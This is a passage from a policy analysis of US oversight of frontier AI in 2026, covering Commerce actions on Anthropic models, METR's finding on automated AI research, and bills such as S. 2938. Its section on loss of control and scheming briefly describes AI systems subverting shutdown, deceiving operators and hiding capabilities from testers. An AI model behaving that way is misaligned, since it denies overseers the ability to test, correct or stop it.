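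The Commerce Department probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Under that law, Commerce can privately inform a company that it needs a license for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has regularly sent letters of this kind about exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The article describes the Anthropic order as unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world.

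Unlike the voluntary framework, the order also affected work inside Anthropic. Foreign employees lost access to the models, which some of them may have been using for research. But the restriction depended on nationality, not the kind of work, so American employees could presumably have continued to use Mythos 5 to develop its successor.

On June 26, Commerce allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these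 commitments or circumstances changed.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but it began with a few trusted partners instead and said the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal." On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

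### The charge of de facto licensing

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to licensing, even though no single one does. The Foundation for American Innovation, on the other side of politics, reaches the same conclusion in its post *What Should Be Done* (2026). It adds that nobody, including "the administration itself", knows what a company must do to get approval. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a pattern of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

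The administration says it dealt with a specific danger and then let the models back on the market. Commerce spokesman Benno Kass told Fortune (2026) that the department had worked "to ensure America remains the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security." Officials feared that the military or intelligence services of China, Russia and other countries could misuse the models, and CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. On this view, the June 12 order was more like a product recall than a license. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

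The recall comparison fits the start of the Anthropic case, because Fable 5 was already on sale. It fits the settlement less well, because that covered models Anthropic had not yet built, and it does not fit the OpenAI case, because the government intervened before the launch. OpenAI described the intervention as a request rather than an order, but it came two weeks after Commerce had shut down a competitor's best models. In practice, both companies needed the government's approval for these models, but two cases in one month do not establish that every frontier model needs it.

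Section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409 offered the companies little protection because it limits only what section 3 authorizes, and Commerce appears to have acted under a separate statute. The Center for American Progress calls the June 12 order a "stark contradiction" of that disclaimer. The June 12 order contradicted the policy Trump had announced, but probably not the wording of Executive Order 14409.

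The process differs from ordinary licensing mainly in its lack of rules. An applicant for a license can usually read the standard, expect an answer by a deadline and appeal a refusal. Anthropic, which lost the most in June, said in its statement that it supports giving the government the power to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

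### METR's finding at Anthropic

The June restrictions concerned cybersecurity. On November 5, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published evidence about automated AI research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The assessment draws on interviews and internal company data that METR's staff reviewed over eleven weeks.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

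The estimate is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) acknowledged that in August, Epoch AI's independent benchmarking had shown no recent speedup.

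In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Crossing it would not have triggered any duty under Executive Order 14409, because the classified benchmark measures hacking. The National Security Agency might well designate the same models, since strong programming skills help with both hacking and AI research, but its testers would be looking for cyber capabilities, not for signs that a company's progress had doubled in speed. The order also does not assign any agency to respond to a finding like METR's.

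METR also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could "accelerate other AI developers." That is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but a weaker one against sharing it confidentially with the government. The Commerce Department could still try to demand such information under the Defense Production Act without making it public.

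Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had warned in August that policymakers were "poorly equipped to measure, understand, and forecast" the automation of AI research. They proposed a trigger under which the government would identify the research activities most likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that exceeded a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff into new applications of AI or into research that makes further automation safer. They did not specify the thresholds, and recommended that CAISI first write guidelines for managing rapid improvements in AI. They wanted Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year for this and its other work, and to pass a law requiring companies to be transparent about how they manage the risks of automated research.

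## Bills in Congress and the AI Risk Evaluation Act

Fist and colleagues were asking Congress for a statute, but Congress had debated oversight triggers for frontier AI since 2023 without enacting any. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced one bill containing such a trigger, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), on September 29, 2025. It would write the 10^26 threshold of Executive Order 14110 into law and tie mandatory federal testing to it.

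### Proposals before 2025

The same two senators had proposed something stronger in September 2023, about seven weeks before Biden signed his order. Their framework, reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), called for an independent body to license companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a license, a company would have to maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. As a statement of principles, the framework left its trigger vague. It gave GPT-4 as an example but no numerical threshold or test, and its high-risk category could have covered a small facial recognition system far from the frontier.

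The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* was much more exact. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced it on December 19, 2024, with another Republican, two Democrats and an independent. It would have covered a model that met all of these conditions:

- its training took more than 10^26 operations
- it was broadly capable, or its developer had designed it for work on biology, chemistry, nuclear or radioactive materials, or cyber capabilities
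- users in the United States could access it

The access condition fits poorly with a review meant to happen before release, when outside users cannot yet reach the model. A developer could also have argued that a model used only by its own researchers did not qualify.

A new office in the Commerce Department would have written a standard evaluation for developers to run themselves. The sponsors called this a "take-home test" (Office of Sen. Maggie Hassan, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). The Commerce office would have had 90 days to review the results and could have prohibited the model's release if the developer had not done enough to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The developer would have received an explanation and could have appealed to the commerce secretary. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited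 model could have gone to prison for up to ten years.

The sponsors promised a "presumption of approval," and the bill largely provided one. Developers had to submit their test results but did not need a certificate, because the ban applied only to models that the office had prohibited. The bill did not explicitly require companies to wait out the 90 days, although the commerce secretary could have set timelines by regulation.

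This bill would not have covered automated AI research. The office could have required tests only for the five listed risks, so a model that could run a research program by itself would have passed if it gave no help with weapons or hacking. The bill lapsed two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

### What S. 2938 would require

Hawley and Blumenthal kept the threshold from the 2024 bill but left out the power to prohibit a release. S. 2938 defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. It does not specify which operations count, and it has no exemption for small companies. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. A joint resolution passes the same way as a statute, so changing the number would be about as hard as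 amending the act. Under Biden's order, the Commerce Department could update the threshold on its own.

The duties apply to anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. This includes anyone who takes steps to start a training run, so the government could get involved before the model is finished.

Each developer would have to take part in a testing program, which the Department of Energy would set up within 90 days of enactment. It would also have to hand over whatever the program needed on request, which could include:

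- the system's code
- its training data
- its weights
- the software that runs it
- details of its training and design

This goes well beyond Executive Order 14110, under which companies had to report on their weights but not supply them.

Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting both duties. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. A year of violations would therefore cost at least $365 million, about five times Heim and Koessler's estimate of the hardware cost of a 10^26 run.

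The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight, including recommended licensing requirements, and then update the plan every year.

The AI Risk Evaluation Act defines "deploy" as giving access "outside the custody of the developer," so a company could use a model for its own research without breaching the ban on deployment. The duty to take part in testing does not depend on release, so the Energy Department could test a model that a company kept to itself. It could also ask about "other aspects" of the system, which might include how much research the system was doing. A company might argue that an internal model is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce," though that would be hard for a firm that sells AI nationwide.

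Automated AI research appears in the bill only in the list of what the oversight plan must cover. The secretary would have to summarize test results on matters such as self-replication, scheming and "automated AI development capabilities." The department would presumably have to test for these abilities and tell Congress what it found, but no result would trigger further duties. The plan would also have to propose ways to continuously monitor AI hardware and cloud computing. If Congress adopted such a proposal, the government might learn that a company was using most of its chips to run automated AI researchers.

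### Loss of control, scheming and superintelligence

The tests would estimate how likely a system is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident." The term covers loss of control, scheming, weaponization by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and significant damage to civil liberties, competition and labor markets.

The definition of loss of control is very broad. It covers a system that subverts a shutdown mechanism, but also one that "behaves contrary to its instruction" or operates beyond the scope its operators intended. Read literally, it would include a chatbot that answers in English after its operator has told it to use French. Only the last item in the definition, a catch-all for unpredictable behavior, requires harm to humanity.

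Scheming is behavior by an AI system that deceives its designers or operators, such as hiding its true capabilities or trying to get around oversight. This idea is narrower but hard to test, because a model that hides its abilities may also hide them from testers.

S. 2938 does not punish incidents or require companies to report them, so these loose definitions are less of a problem than they would be in a law that punished incidents. The danger is that testers would count so many trivial failures that the serious ones became hard to see.

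The Act defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, three characteristics. It can work autonomously for long stretches toward broad goals, it can match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks, and it may be able to change its own functions in ways that could plausibly escape human control. Matching people at those tasks is enough, which is a lower bar than the word "superintelligence" suggests. The self-modification criterion comes close to covering automated AI research, but a system that designs a better successor under close supervision would not meet it. If superintelligence "seems likely to arise," the program must develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization." None of these options could be used unless Congress passed another law.

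### Mandatory testing without a passing grade

S. 2938 requires developers to "participate" in the testing program, a term it does not define, and requires the department to "offer" testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the bill as forcing developers to submit models for testing before release, which is probably how the program would operate, though the bill's wording is looser. The bill sets no score that a model must reach, so a developer could release a model without violating S. 2938 even if the tests showed that it could help someone make a nerve agent.

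The bill would not create a licensing system. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) agrees that the Energy Department would get no power to regulate developers, but calls the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" because of the penalties for withholding information. It also predicts that active regulation would follow, which seems likely because the secretary would have to recommend licensing requirements within a year.

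Delay is a more immediate concern. The bill sets no deadline for finishing the tests and no limit on requests for material, and a developer could not release its model until it had answered every request. An official who distrusted a model could keep asking for more, and the bill provides no appeal. The 2024 bill gave the government an explicit veto, but it also included a 90-day limit and a right of appeal, so it protected developers better in this respect.

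### Arguments for and against the bill

Hawley and Blumenthal made their case again in September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside systems. They told congressional leaders in a letter that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). METR's work at Anthropic supports their argument because it depended on the company's cooperation, whereas under S. 2938 a federal agency could have demanded evidence about the models above the threshold. The bill would also commit Congress to very little, since the agency would collect test results first and the choice of rules would be left for later.

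House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should "not smother American innovation," according to Solender. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX" and argued that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry and that China would not hold back. These are objections to regulating AI at all, so they have less force against a bill that sets no safety standard.

The details of S. 2938 raise better objections. A government collection of the most advanced model weights would attract foreign spies, as Mace feared a list of clusters would. The bill's tests would be classified, but unlike the 2024 bill, it doesn't require procedures to protect companies' secrets. It also provides no new money, as Chemical Facility Security News points out, whereas the 2024 bill authorized $50 million. An underfunded program would test slowly, which could delay releases. A small firm that substantially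 modified a freely available model above the threshold would face the same minimum fine as OpenAI.

The science of testing for these risks may also be too immature. Commenting on a different federal proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that metrics for loss of control and recursive self-improvement (AI repeatedly improving AI) did not yet exist. This is a weak objection to S. 2938, which is partly meant to develop such tests, though it would be a strong objection to banning models based on them.

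### How well 10^26 operations tracks capability

The most serious problem with S. 2938 is its training compute threshold. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. S. 2938 would not have covered those models, including some that had advanced the frontier, however good they were at hacking or AI research. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute were typically too high, so an agency relying on outside estimates could have wrongly assumed that the models met the threshold.

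Better algorithms are the main reason. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that took 10^26 operations one year would take far fewer the next:

10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25

After two years it would take about 2.8 × 10^24. Nobody can be confident that the rate will hold for the seven years the program would last, but even much slower progress would leave the threshold badly out of date. Automated AI research would probably make this happen sooner, since it produces more efficient algorithms. The threshold would then become less useful just as the development it failed to measure sped up.

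Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that the thresholds still cover the largest training runs, and apply before there is a model to test. Kaplan himself called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company that combines the best algorithms with the largest run also tends to reach new abilities before its competitors.

This is a good reason to keep a compute threshold, but not to rely on it alone. In 2026, the largest training runs no longer always produced the most capable models, and S. 2938 has no other way to bring a model under oversight. It would help to let the Energy Department lower the threshold without a new act of Congress, or to add a capability threshold, as Heim and Koessler recommend.

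A House draft from June 2026 took another approach and regulated the company instead of the individual model, according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It applied roughly to developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A single large training run could bring the whole company under the rules, including for its more efficient models.

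### State laws and the defense act

S. 2938 was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Legisletter's *S. 2938* still listed that referral as the latest action in June 2026. Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote that September, but it does not appear to have received one by early December.

Congress spent more effort in 2025 on whether states could regulate AI than on federal oversight bills. In May, the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. If the original ban had become law, California probably could not have enforced SB 53. The federal government would have blocked state oversight triggers while having no binding trigger of its own.

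Republican leaders then tried to add a similar ban to the annual defense act for fiscal 2026, but gave up in December 2025. The act, which Trump signed that month, contains provisions on advanced AI. It requires the Defense Department to set up a steering committee on future systems, including artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), and a team to develop a common way of assessing the models the department uses. It also calls for security requirements for AI contractors, which are triggered by selling to the military rather than by training a powerful model.

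The dispute over state laws resumed in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the House draft with the revenue test. The draft would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The next month Obernolte helped introduce the FRONTIER Act, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes as a system of audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size.

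### Bills on automated AI research in 2026

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act was probably the first of the 2026 bills to focus on automated AI research. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced it in the House that summer. According to the announcement from Whitesides' office, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, CAISI would track how well AI systems conduct AI research, and its pre-deployment tests would have to measure this ability directly. CAISI could also request a company's internal figures, including estimates of how much work AI completed without human review.

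The government would learn far more from those figures than from a count of training operations. But the bill builds on CAISI's existing agreements with developers, and Whitesides' office describes a power to request the figures rather than compel their disclosure. A company that wanted to hide a sudden acceleration could presumably stay out of the agreements.

Other members wanted outright bans. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that in September, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a ban on superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna of California planned a bill with criminal penalties that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards existed, according to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026). Such a ban would need a precise definition of self-improvement.

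The SAFE AI Act takes a more workable approach. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of the bill on November 19. Jacobs argued that "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A full discussion draft followed in early December.

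*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment, which would address the gap in S. 2938's definition of "deploy." The commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could limit how fast a company's capabilities grow or the resources it puts into developing frontier models, and could require "meaningful human oversight" of the work. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

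That power would be much stronger than any in earlier federal instruments, though CAISI would have to decide when to use it. Most of the draft's measures would also not take effect for 18 months. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, algorithms would become about fifteen times more efficient in that time.

Two other bills under consideration in early December would also let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model, which makes it a true licensing bill. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Neither bill nor the SAFE AI Act would override stronger state laws, unlike the House draft of June.

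None of these bills had passed by early December 2026. Those already introduced will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.
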